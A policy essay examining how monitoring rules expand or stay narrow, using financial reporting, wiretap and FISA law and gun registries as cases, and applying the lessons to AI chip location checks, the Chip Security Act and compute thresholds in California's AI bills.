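A monitoring rule can outgrow its purpose in at least four ways:

1. A fixed threshold catches more people as prices rise or machines get faster.
2. Someone widens a definition, so that a rule written for telephone companies also covers internet providers.
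3. An agency finds a new use for data it already holds.
4. A duty to report an activity becomes a duty to get permission for it.

A monitoring threshold can come to cover more activity without anyone deciding to expand it, and an agency can reuse its own data without outsiders noticing. Regulators can sometimes widen a definition by reinterpreting it. Turning a reporting requirement into a permit requirement usually takes a new law, so opponents can contest the change when legislators vote on it.

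If Congress required chip owners to report their chips' locations and ten years later, after open debate, decided to license computers, that would be a change of policy and not necessarily function creep. The reporting law would be partly responsible only if it had made licensing easier to pass or enforce.

### What a slippery-slope argument has to show

The claim that one rule will lead to a worse one is weak without an explanation of how. In 2003, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh catalogued the possible mechanisms, including lower costs. A register of gun owners makes confiscating guns much cheaper, so a legislature that would have rejected registration and confiscation together may approve confiscation once the register exists. A register of AI chips could similarly make it cheaper to introduce licences for operating them.

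The argument also has to compare the chance of Congress requiring operating licences with and without location checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance over ten years is 10% if Congress never requires location checks and 15% if it does. The checks then account for only 5 of those 15 percentage points. Someone who thinks licences would be a disaster may still find that increase too large. But if an outside event, such as a serious AI accident, would bring in licences either way, the checks add very little to the chance.

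Past laws can show that monitoring rules sometimes spread beyond their first purpose, but they can't reliably show how often. People remember the powers that grew, and few historians write about reporting rules that stayed limited. Schemes that stayed narrow or shrank therefore deserve as much attention as the well-known ones that expanded.

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1974. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a letter that nobody had ever updated the threshold. US consumer prices have risen roughly eightfold since 1972:

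$10,000 × 8 = $80,000

The $10,000 threshold from 1972 would now be about $80,000 if it had risen with inflation. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that $10,000 once bought two Corvettes, and that the Supreme Court accepted the figure because such transactions were "abnormally large".

Banks and other businesses filed about 16 million of these reports a year in the mid-2000s. By the committee's count they filed about 21.5 million in 2025. That is slower growth than the shrinking threshold would suggest, probably because people now pay for so much by card. Most of the reports sit unread. In 2024 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of them. If that share held for 2025, investigators would look at

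21.5 million × 0.054 ≈ 1.2 million

and leave about 20 million alone. Investigators can reply that they don't know in advance which report they will need. But that is an argument for keeping files on everyone.

The scheme has also spread to more businesses, a new purpose and a new kind of report. A 2026 proposal from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, lists dealers in precious metals, credit card operators and loan companies among the businesses with duties under the same law. Investment advisers are due to join them in 2028. Congress originally wanted the records for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it added intelligence work against terrorism. In the 1990s the government began requiring reports of suspicious transactions, typically those of $5,000 or more, and the bank may not tell the customer that it has filed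 one.

Near the Mexican border, the threshold for reporting cash transactions has fallen. In 2025 FinCEN ordered some money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges, to report those above $200. A later order raised that to $1,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. The version in force from March to September 2026 made businesses check and record identity documents even for customers they knew, according to PolicyRisk's summary of that order. Each order lasts only a few months, but FinCEN keeps issuing new ones. The latest covers businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

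In other areas, the Treasury has been pulling back on financial monitoring. FinCEN's director said in July 2026 that officials might raise the reporting thresholds, after lawmakers from both parties pressed her to (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said much the same in September, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). In October FinCEN dropped two cryptocurrency proposals. One covered "mixers", which pool coins to hide who is paying whom, and the other covered wallets that people hold themselves (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*).

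In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also withdrew a plan, pending for six years, to cut the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Regulators do try to lower thresholds, and sometimes they fail. Inflation, however, has reduced the real value of the $10,000 threshold without any action by regulators.

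### Wiretap access and Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build their networks so they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Congress exempted "information services", which excluded most of the internet.

Ten years later the FBI and other agencies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to extend the duty to the internet. In 2005 the FCC did so for broadband providers and for internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and gave them until May 2007 to comply. It relied on a clause in the Act covering services that have replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006 by two votes to one.

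This widened the definition, but it was fairly defensible, because a call over the internet is still a call and the police still needed a court order to listen. The FBI later wanted similar access to messaging apps and social networks, which the FCC's clause did not cover. Officials discussed a bill for several years from about 2010, but Congress never passed one, so CALEA spread only as far as its existing wording allowed.

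In October 2024, news outlets reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese government, had broken into several large American phone companies and apparently reached the systems used for wiretaps. The FBI confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. Chinese intelligence could use that information to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching. The hackers had also stolen call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics.

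Critics of built-in access often cite the Salt Typhoon hack, which they rightly say shows that a system made for the police can end up serving spies. But the hackers got in mostly through weaknesses in ordinary network equipment rather than through the wiretap law's requirements, and phone companies would keep call records for billing even without that law. The hack itself was not mission creep, since it did not involve American officials extending a monitoring rule. It does show indirectly why such extensions carry a security risk. Every network that the FCC brought under the wiretap law in 2005 needed its own interception system, which gave intruders more to attack. A register of chip locations would also become a more valuable target if officials added customers' names to it.

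In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged phone companies to secure their whole networks against intruders. A new majority on the commission withdrew that ruling in November 2025, but CALEA's requirement to provide access remained in force.

### Section 702 and the data centres

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. A special court instead approves the general procedures once a year. The agencies had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), 349,823 in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI may search the collection for Americans' communications without a warrant.

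The law originally covered phone companies, email services and other "electronic communication service providers". In 2022 an unnamed company refused to take part, and the court agreed that it did not fit the definition. NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill* cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that the case concerned a data centre service, which does not itself let users send or receive messages.

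Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions, which include homes and restaurants. Almost any other business with a router could be covered. Attorney General Garland (2024) called the change "narrowly tailored", but Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who had advised the court in the 2022 case, disagreed. According to the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, he said officials had written the amendment so broadly because they would not name the type of company they wanted to cover.

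The Senate Intelligence Committee tried to reassure critics in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Congressional Record, 2024), which says that Congress intends the definition to cover "exclusively" the type of provider in the court case and that the number of companies involved is "extremely small". The committee also promised to write this limit into law, and Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified* reproduces the committee's draft. But Congress left the limit out of that year's final defence act, so the broad wording remained.

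This is the best recent example of a widened definition, and it concerns the same kind of business that the chip rules regulate. There is no public evidence that the government has used the wording against anyone other than data centres, though much of any such evidence would be secret.

Section 702 has also narrowed in some ways. The 2024 law permanently banned collecting messages that merely mention a target, though it also added drug trafficking to the subjects that agencies may investigate. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

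Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress failed to renew it in 2026. In April, Republican defections defeated both a five-year and an 18-month extension in the House. Congress then passed a second stopgap, for 45 days, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111 (WYSU (2026), carrying an NPR report). On 11 June a further short extension failed by 198 to 218, and the authority lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008 (Recording Law's *FISA Section 702 Lapses for the First Time After House Vote (2026)* (2026)).

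Collection continued after Section 702 expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court approvals from before the expiry stay valid until they run out. The latest approval dates from March 2026, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrived, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and civil-liberties groups wanted a warrant requirement first. One pending bill would renew the law unchanged, and another would add the warrant requirement and narrow the definition of a provider. The expiry date has given bargaining power to Section 702's critics, but also to the agencies, since the broad definition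 of a provider became law in 2024 as part of a renewal.

### Schemes that stayed narrow or shrank

For years the National Security Agency collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. From 2006 it relied on a law that let investigators demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and it argued in secret that every call record was relevant. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in June 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and in June Congress banned bulk collection under that law. The programme ended on 29 November 2015.

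Afterwards phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those connected to a particular suspect. The NSA found that it was receiving records it had no right to, suspended the revised programme by early 2019, and lost the authority when it expired in March 2020. The original programme is an example of both creep and its reversal. It was easier to give up because an official oversight board had found no case in which it made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

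The ban on a federal gun registry has lasted longer. A 1986 federal statute forbids the government to use regulations to set up a system for registering firearms, their owners or their sales, though an older registry of machine guns and a few other weapons still exists. Dealers keep the sales records, and when the police recover a gun, federal agents trace it by asking the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the shop. The background-check system must delete its record of an approved buyer within 24 hours.

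The ban on a general gun registry has held for 40 years, despite constant pressure. Gun dealers who close down must send their records to the ATF, which held more than 900 million of them by 2021, mostly as scanned images that staff cannot search by a buyer's name. In 2016 the GAO found that two of the ATF's data systems did not comply with limits set by Congress, and the ATF deleted the offending records. The ban makes every trace take longer than a database search would.

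Company-ownership reporting narrowed the most abruptly. A law passed in January 2021 required most small American companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them, so that criminals could not hide behind shell companies. FinCEN expected more than 32 million companies to report in 2024. In March 2025, after a series of lawsuits, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. That removed more than 99% of the companies originally covered. The law itself has not changed, so a later Treasury could try to restore the requirement.

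### Why some rules grow and others don't

Whether monitoring rules spread depends largely on which side needs the government to act. Opponents of the cash report have had little success persuading officials to raise its threshold, even as inflation erodes the threshold's value. Supporters of a gun registry have had similarly little success persuading Congress to repeal the ban on one.

Monitoring rules are also easier to limit when the people affected know about them. Gun owners know that gun rules affect them and vote accordingly, and the owners of small companies had forms to fill in and faced daily fines. A bank customer may never think about the report on her deposit. The foreigners whom the NSA targets under Section 702 can't vote in American elections, and opposition to the law grew largely because the NSA also collects Americans' messages under it.

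A monitoring programme's usefulness only partly explains whether it lasts. The bulk phone programme achieved little and ended, while Section 702, which supplies material for more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, has always had powerful defenders. But banks still have to file cash reports even though investigators ignore nearly all of them.

By these tests, compute rules look more likely to expand than a gun registry. The companies they burden are mostly foreign, and customers may not know why a data centre collects their ownership records. But chip buyers and sellers are few, rich and well organised. They will probably fight any extension that reduces their sales, and resist less if it reduces only their customers' privacy.

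### How compute rules have changed since 2022

A compute threshold can erode much faster than a cash threshold. BIS's remote access rule applies from the equivalent of about 760 H100s, a chip from 2022, or 330 B200s, a chip from 2024:

760 ÷ 330 ≈ 2.3

If chips kept improving by a factor of 2.3 every two years, the number needed to reach the threshold would fall eightfold in about five years, to roughly 40. Inflation took half a century to reduce the real value of the cash-reporting threshold by the same factor. Chips may improve more slowly than that, but the number needed would still fall.

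An earlier American rule also came to cover more than it was meant to, but officials adjusted it. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of fast computers according to how many millions of theoretical operations they performed each second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, and in 1999 it covered the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that Apple then advertised as a kind of weapon. The government raised one key threshold from 2,000 million operations per second in the mid-1990s to 190,000 million by 2002. Computer makers had lobbied hard for the change because an outdated limit cost them sales. Banks' complaints about cash reports have achieved less, perhaps because a bank that files a report still keeps its customer.

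The controls on AI chips have so far moved in both directions:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed to ship advanced AI chips to China | New control |
| October 2023 | Licence also needed to sell them to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries; White House orders reports on very large training runs | Wider |
| January 2025 | Biden issues the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule; a week later Trump revokes the order on training reports | Wider, then narrower |
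| January 2026 | BIS allows some sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to China | Looser, with more customer checks |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule takes effect; BIS repeals the AI Diffusion Rule | Wider for remote use, narrower for shipments |

Freer trade in chips can mean more monitoring of the people who use them, which complicates the libertarian argument. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, it required the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers. A ban on the chip would have needed no such screening.

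Extending the rules to Chinese-owned companies abroad stayed close to their original aim, because Chinese firms could otherwise buy the chips in other countries (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*).

Extending the rules from shipments to remote use is a bigger step, because BIS had told companies since 2009 that supplying computing over the cloud was outside its rules. But the purpose is still to keep advanced computing from Chinese companies, and a company that rents a chip gets much the same benefit as one that buys it. Officials were also open about the idea, and the House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, ten months before BIS acted under its existing powers. As in the FCC's decision on internet calls, an agency widened a definition to keep up with technology. The side effect is more worrying than the purpose, because data centres now have reason to ask every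 large customer who its owners are.

The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers is closer to mission creep, because it relied on an emergency declared over foreign hacking to require reports on AI training, which is not hacking. But President Biden ordered those reports openly, and his successor cancelled the requirement before any cloud provider had sent one.

The fastest change needed no official decision. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to offer its location software as "an optional software update", according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that within a year Nvidia had decided to make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers.

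### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, has been open about wanting more than location checks. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported in early May, before he had introduced a bill, that he wanted rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill that followed required tracking but only a study of the startup restriction.

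That month Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, explained the whole plan to an audience of AI safety researchers. A chip would check for a valid licence each time it started up and would not run without one. The owner might have to renew the licence every six months. No single government would control the system. Foster suggested that six countries with essential roles in the chip supply chain could each hold part of the signing key, and any four could together issue a licence.

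The licence would also serve a purpose beyond preventing smuggling. Foster expects governments to require the owners of large clusters to report what they are doing, and licence renewals would let officials enforce that. He gave the example of Elon Musk, an American, who might decide that he no longer had to report and would then have to discuss it when his licence came up for renewal. Foster hopes that international AI safety conferences will eventually set the conditions for a licence, which he called his "endgame".

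Rep. Foster had not changed his mind by 12 November 2026, when MIT Technology Review published an interview in which he promised a licensing bill for 2027. Two summaries of the interview, Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), do not mention a minimum cluster size. That threshold would determine whether the rule covered a university laboratory or only companies like Musk's.

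Foster's plan would make two of the changes that critics fear. It would turn a location check into a permission to operate, and it would use an anti-smuggling tool to govern AI developers at home. Still, the plan is openly debated policy rather than mission creep. Foster announced it before the Chip Security Act existed, the bill's sponsors reduced it to a study, and it would need a separate vote. Legislators who support location checks could therefore still vote against licences.

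But critics are not imagining the connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill's "sole function" would be to confirm a chip's approximate region. That may be a fair account of the text, but one of the bill's main backers sees it as the first half of a larger system. The version he described was also more precise. A trusted device inside the data centre would query each chip and expect an answer within 10 microseconds. Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so

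10 × 300 m ÷ 2 = 1,500 m

and the chip must be within about a mile. Manufacturers and distributors would keep a database of where all their chips were.

That database would make a licensing agency's job much easier by giving it a complete list of chips and owners, which is Volokh's point about gun registers. This is true although Foster calls location checks and operating licences "independent", and a chip could check its licence without anyone knowing where it was. Political support matters more. Foster compared winning agreement on detecting smuggled chips to "pushing on an open door", because hardly anyone in Congress defends smugglers. Licences for American companies would meet far stronger resistance, and location checks would do little to weaken it. Sledge reports that both chambers are about to change hands, so Foster, a Democrat, should find it easier to get a hearing in 2027, but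 he would still need a president willing to sign the bill.

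## Whether narrow drafting can keep the rules narrow

The most direct way to stop a location check from becoming an operating licence is to write limits into the law that creates the check. Members of Congress have tried this with the Chip Security Act, which they rewrote heavily between May 2025 and June 2026. Most of their changes narrowed the bill, but a few widened it, and the June text still doesn't limit how long officials may keep the data or what else they may use it for.

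### How the Chip Security Act changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days, and then decide what other functions the chips should have. In June 2026 he offered a rewritten version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

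| Subject | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check must show | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" | Narrower |
| Products covered | Chips and computers in listed export categories | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centres | Narrower |
| Reports to BIS | When a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require one whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Wider |
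| Aims of later requirements | Export compliance, stopping unauthorised use, tracking smugglers, and "any national security or foreign policy objective" | Export compliance, detecting diversion, tracking smugglers, American technology leadership and smooth implementation | Narrower |
| Methods Commerce must study | Tamper-proofing, workload verification, altering illicitly acquired chips, any other suitable method | Tamper-proofing, any other suitable method | Narrower, with a catch-all |
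| Whether Commerce must impose the methods it favours | Yes | No, but it may | Narrower |
| Kill switches, geofencing, hardware changes | No mention | The section does not "direct" Commerce to require them | Slightly narrower |
| Chips in the United States | No mention, though the duties apply only to exports | The section does not "direct" Commerce to cover them | Little change |
| Government record | Commerce may record each chip's location and current end user | The same | None |
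| Who must supply data for the record | Holders of export licences | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips | Wider |
| Retention limit, reuse limit, expiry date | None | None | None |

The change in the first row improves privacy. A check that only has to show a chip isn't in China can use a distant server and a generous time limit, whereas the 2025 wording could have justified tracing the chip to a particular building.

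The restriction to data-centre products settles most of the doubt about gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which the amendment would exempt. But the exemption depends on how the maker designs and markets a product, not on where the owner keeps it. If a researcher in Toronto bought a second-hand H100 for her flat, it would still be covered.

The bill became narrower in stages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text from July, already had a clause about kill switches and geofencing (making a chip refuse to work outside an approved area). By late August, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) had dropped workload verification but still let Commerce look for mechanisms to serve any foreign policy objective it chose. The phrase about foreign policy objectives was removed later.

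The June 2026 version weakened two of the August draft's limits. The August draft did not require Commerce to mandate "hardware-based" location checks or any mechanism that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The June version excludes only checks that need physical changes to the hardware and mechanisms that would "meaningfully" undermine security. The first change is sensible, because even a software check relies on a secret key inside the chip. The second allows some added security risk, and the amendment doesn't define "meaningfully".

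### What the kill-switch clause does

Under the June amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch. Commerce could still choose to require one, if it has the power. CSIS described a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, but none of the House texts from July 2025, August 2025 or June 2026 contains such a prohibition.

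Drafters have at least three ways to write such a clause:

1. Nothing in this section *directs* the Secretary to require a kill switch.
2. Nothing in this section *authorises* the Secretary to require a kill switch.
3. The Secretary *may not* require a kill switch under this or any other law.

The first, which Huizenga used, leaves the choice to Commerce. The second would stop Commerce from relying on the Chip Security Act, though it could look for authority elsewhere. Only the third would rule out a kill switch until Congress voted again.

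The amendment itself might give Commerce the power to require kill switches. Two years after enactment, Commerce must assess possible "enhancements", including any method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and may then require those it chooses. A kill switch would prevent unauthorised use. A chipmaker could reply that the enhancements are mainly meant to detect smuggling, and that Congress presumably named kill switches to rule them out. That is probably the better reading, but the clause should be clear enough not to depend on a legal argument.

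Commerce also has older powers, which a narrow new law doesn't limit unless Congress says so. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the permanent law behind most American export controls, BIS can attach conditions to an export licence. It used such conditions to make Chinese buyers of the H200 screen their own customers. Even if the Chip Security Act never passed, BIS could perhaps make a shutdown function a condition of selling to a risky country. The June amendment leaves its other enforcement powers intact.

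Chips inside the United States are better protected, although the amendment uses the same weak verb for them. Its requirements apply only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Commerce would need a different law to impose location checks on a university cluster in Ohio, because export law gives it little authority over a machine that never leaves the state.

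### Countries, failed checks and end users

The amendment defines a "destination of concern" as a country under a US arms embargo or "any other country determined by the Secretary". It gives no criteria for adding one. A longer list would mean more than extra paperwork, because a timing check has to be more precise when the forbidden country is close by. A chip in central Singapore can show that it isn't in mainland China or Hainan with any reply faster than about 19 milliseconds. If the Secretary added Malaysia, whose coast is about 20 km away, the limit would be

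2 × 20 km ÷ 200 km per ms = 0.2 ms

That is roughly a hundred times stricter. It would require a landmark server very close to the chip, and the results would narrow the chip's location to one district of the city. Commerce could accept inspections or sworn statements instead, but one official's decision about a country would still have changed how much the system reveals.

The new trigger for reports is another step backwards. Under the 2025 bill, a company had to contact BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip had gone astray. The June amendment lets Commerce demand a report when a check merely fails to clear a chip, after a reasonable time for the company to investigate or repair the fault. Honest chips fail timing checks for dull reasons, such as a slow connection. Suppose 500,000 chips abroad take a monthly test and 1% of the honest ones fail:

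500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 failures a month

Most false alarms would disappear once someone checked the cable. The rest would put lawful owners in a government file because the owners could not prove they had done nothing wrong.

The record of locations and end users worries privacy advocates for good reason, and its most important term, "end user", is undefined. In ordinary export practice, the end user of a chip in a rented data centre is usually the company that runs the data centre. On that reading, the record would list companies and buildings. But the amendment also directs Commerce to look for ways to detect chips that someone has illegally "accessed", and BIS has recently begun to regulate remote use. If officials decided that cloud customers are end users too, the record would also cover them, without a new vote in Congress.

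The drafters noticed that the clause was vague. The August 2025 text contains a question in brackets, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", and two possible answers, which would have limited the duty to information about a particular export or a particular licence. Either limit would have been useful. The June 2026 version has neither, and it extends the duty to supply information well beyond licence holders, potentially to a firm that guards the chips. A company that refused to supply the information would be violating export control law.

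The amendment sets no deadline for deleting entries and does not forbid Commerce to use the record for other purposes. The location requirement has no expiry date, so the checks and the record could continue indefinitely. Only the oversight has an end date. Commerce must report to Congress on possible enhancements after two years and then annually for three more, so the reports would stop about five years after enactment. They would cover the technology and its costs, but would not have to mention how often officials searched the record or why.

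The amendment includes some privacy provisions. Commerce must consult privacy experts, prioritise reducing confidentiality risks when it develops enhancements, and propose ways to apply the rules flexibly in countries with data-protection laws. It may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A data centre in Munich might therefore face lighter requirements than one in Johor, where the law gives its operator less leverage.

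### Secrecy and court review

The June amendment borrows two provisions from the Export Control Reform Act. One of them, section 1761(h), bars BIS from publicly releasing information it obtains through licensing, reporting and enforcement, unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. A rival company or a journalist could not get the chip record through a freedom-of-information request, though Congress and its auditors could still see it.

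This protects trade secrets, which a Malaysian data-centre operator probably cares about most. It gives much less protection to anyone who fears the government, because the same provision requires officials to share information relevant to enforcement with other agencies that enforce export controls. The provision also makes misuse harder to discover, because a developer who suspected that her name was in the record would have no easy way to find out.

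Section 1762 exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. That law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect, and lets people harmed by the rule ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. BIS routinely cites the exemption when it puts rules into force before taking comments. The government wants the exemption because export controls involve diplomacy and classified information, and because announcing a new control months in advance gives buyers time to stock up.

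The exemption weakens every other limit in the amendment. Huizenga's text requires a proposed rule within 270 days and "robust consultation" with the public before the final one. If Commerce skipped the consultation, or read "end user" to include cloud customers, a company could not bring the usual lawsuit. It could still raise a constitutional claim, and perhaps argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, but courts rarely accept that last argument. Congress would mostly have to enforce the limits itself, and it tends to complain when a control is too weak.

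### The version Congress may pass

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced that the committee had approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's June amendment on chips does not seem to have reached the House floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists floor amendments to the defence bill, includes his proposal on sharing missile technology with Britain and Australia but apparently not the chip amendment.

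The bill's best chance is the final negotiations between the two chambers. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. His support matters because his committee is responsible for export controls. No text newer than the June amendment seems to be public, and the negotiators could still change the wording. For example, the House dropped the original Senate bill's study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips.

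Some supporters think the House version is already too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text the committee passed in March provides for "periodic" inspections, which give a smuggler time to hide the evidence. Rehman would prefer random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. This is a reasonable point about enforcement, and it means that lawmakers who want to keep the bill narrow will face pressure to toughen it once a smuggler evades the checks.

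### California's two bills

The Chip Security Act concerns chips abroad. California's legislature came close to creating a system of customer checks at home in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill is best known for its safety duties on AI developers, but it also had a section on computing clusters. A cluster counted if its peak speed was at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Using the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, that is

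10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,000 chips

When a customer used enough computing to train one of the largest models, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to log the IP address, date and time of each visit, keep records of its compliance for seven years, and provide those records to the state's attorney general on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running.

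These rules would have applied to Americans and foreigners alike. In some ways they were more intrusive than the 2024 federal proposal, under which most customers wouldn't have had to state their purpose. But the high threshold would have exempted bloggers, students and nearly every company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for reasons that had little to do with customers' privacy. He thought a law based on the size and cost of models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous.

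Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require cloud operators to identify customers or to be able to shut them down.

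SB 53 is good evidence that a government can regulate the largest AI developers without making cloud providers keep records on their customers. Its weakness is that it relies on developers to come forward. A secretive company that trained a huge model on rented chips would break the law by staying silent, and no provider would have to report it. This hardly matters for well-known companies in California, but it would matter much more for a rule meant to find people who are hiding.

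### What a fixed threshold covers after ten years

Both California bills used 10²⁶ operations, and the cost of reaching that figure determines whom such a rule affects. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, give a realistic basis for an estimate. Training the largest version took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need

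30.84 million × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁵) ≈ 81 million chip-hours

81 million × $2 ≈ $162 million

Rounding to 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second gives 69 million chip-hours and a cost of $139 million. The $2 hourly rent per chip is the least certain number here, because rents rise when chips are scarce.

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continues and rents follow, there will be four doublings in ten years:

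$162 million ÷ 2⁴ ≈ $10 million

| Threshold in operations | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 81 million | $162 million | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ | 8.1 million | $16 million | $1 million |
| 10²⁴ | 810,000 | $1.6 million | $100,000 |
| 10²³ | 81,000 | $162,000 | $10,000 |

So a rule that covers a handful of giant companies now would cover many start-ups and some university consortia in ten years, even if legislators never amended it. If they lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, a single research grant could pay for enough computing to reach it. The last row shows the threshold that the revoked 2023 executive order set for biological models, and by then a keen amateur could afford enough computing to reach that one.

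SB 1047's $100 million cost test, which would have risen with inflation, would have partly addressed this. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $100 million within two years, and from then on coverage would depend on the dollar figure. After ten years, $100 million would buy about 10²⁷ operations. The law would have kept covering only the richest developers without being amended. SB 53's revenue test works similarly for the heavier duties, though a wealthy private university might also meet the revenue threshold.

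There may also be pressure to lower thresholds, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If developers could train some of the most capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, those models would fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

A legislator who worries about dangerous abilities will therefore want a lower threshold just as falling prices bring more people above the existing one, while a civil-liberties critic will want a higher one. They want the threshold to measure different things. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, the threshold can rise as chips improve, because what matters is how a cluster compares with the largest ones. But a computation that is dangerous today because it could help someone design a pathogen will be just as dangerous when it costs a sixteenth as much.

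Regulators could avoid the dispute by testing what finished models can do. This approach suits a law aimed at developers, such as SB 53. But a cloud provider can't use such a test to decide which new customers to identify, because those customers haven't built their models yet.

### Which safeguards stop which kind of creep

Rules can expand beyond their purpose when thresholds erode, definitions widen, old data gets new uses, or a duty to report becomes a requirement to get permission. No single safeguard prevents all four, and some that sound strong don't fully prevent any of them.

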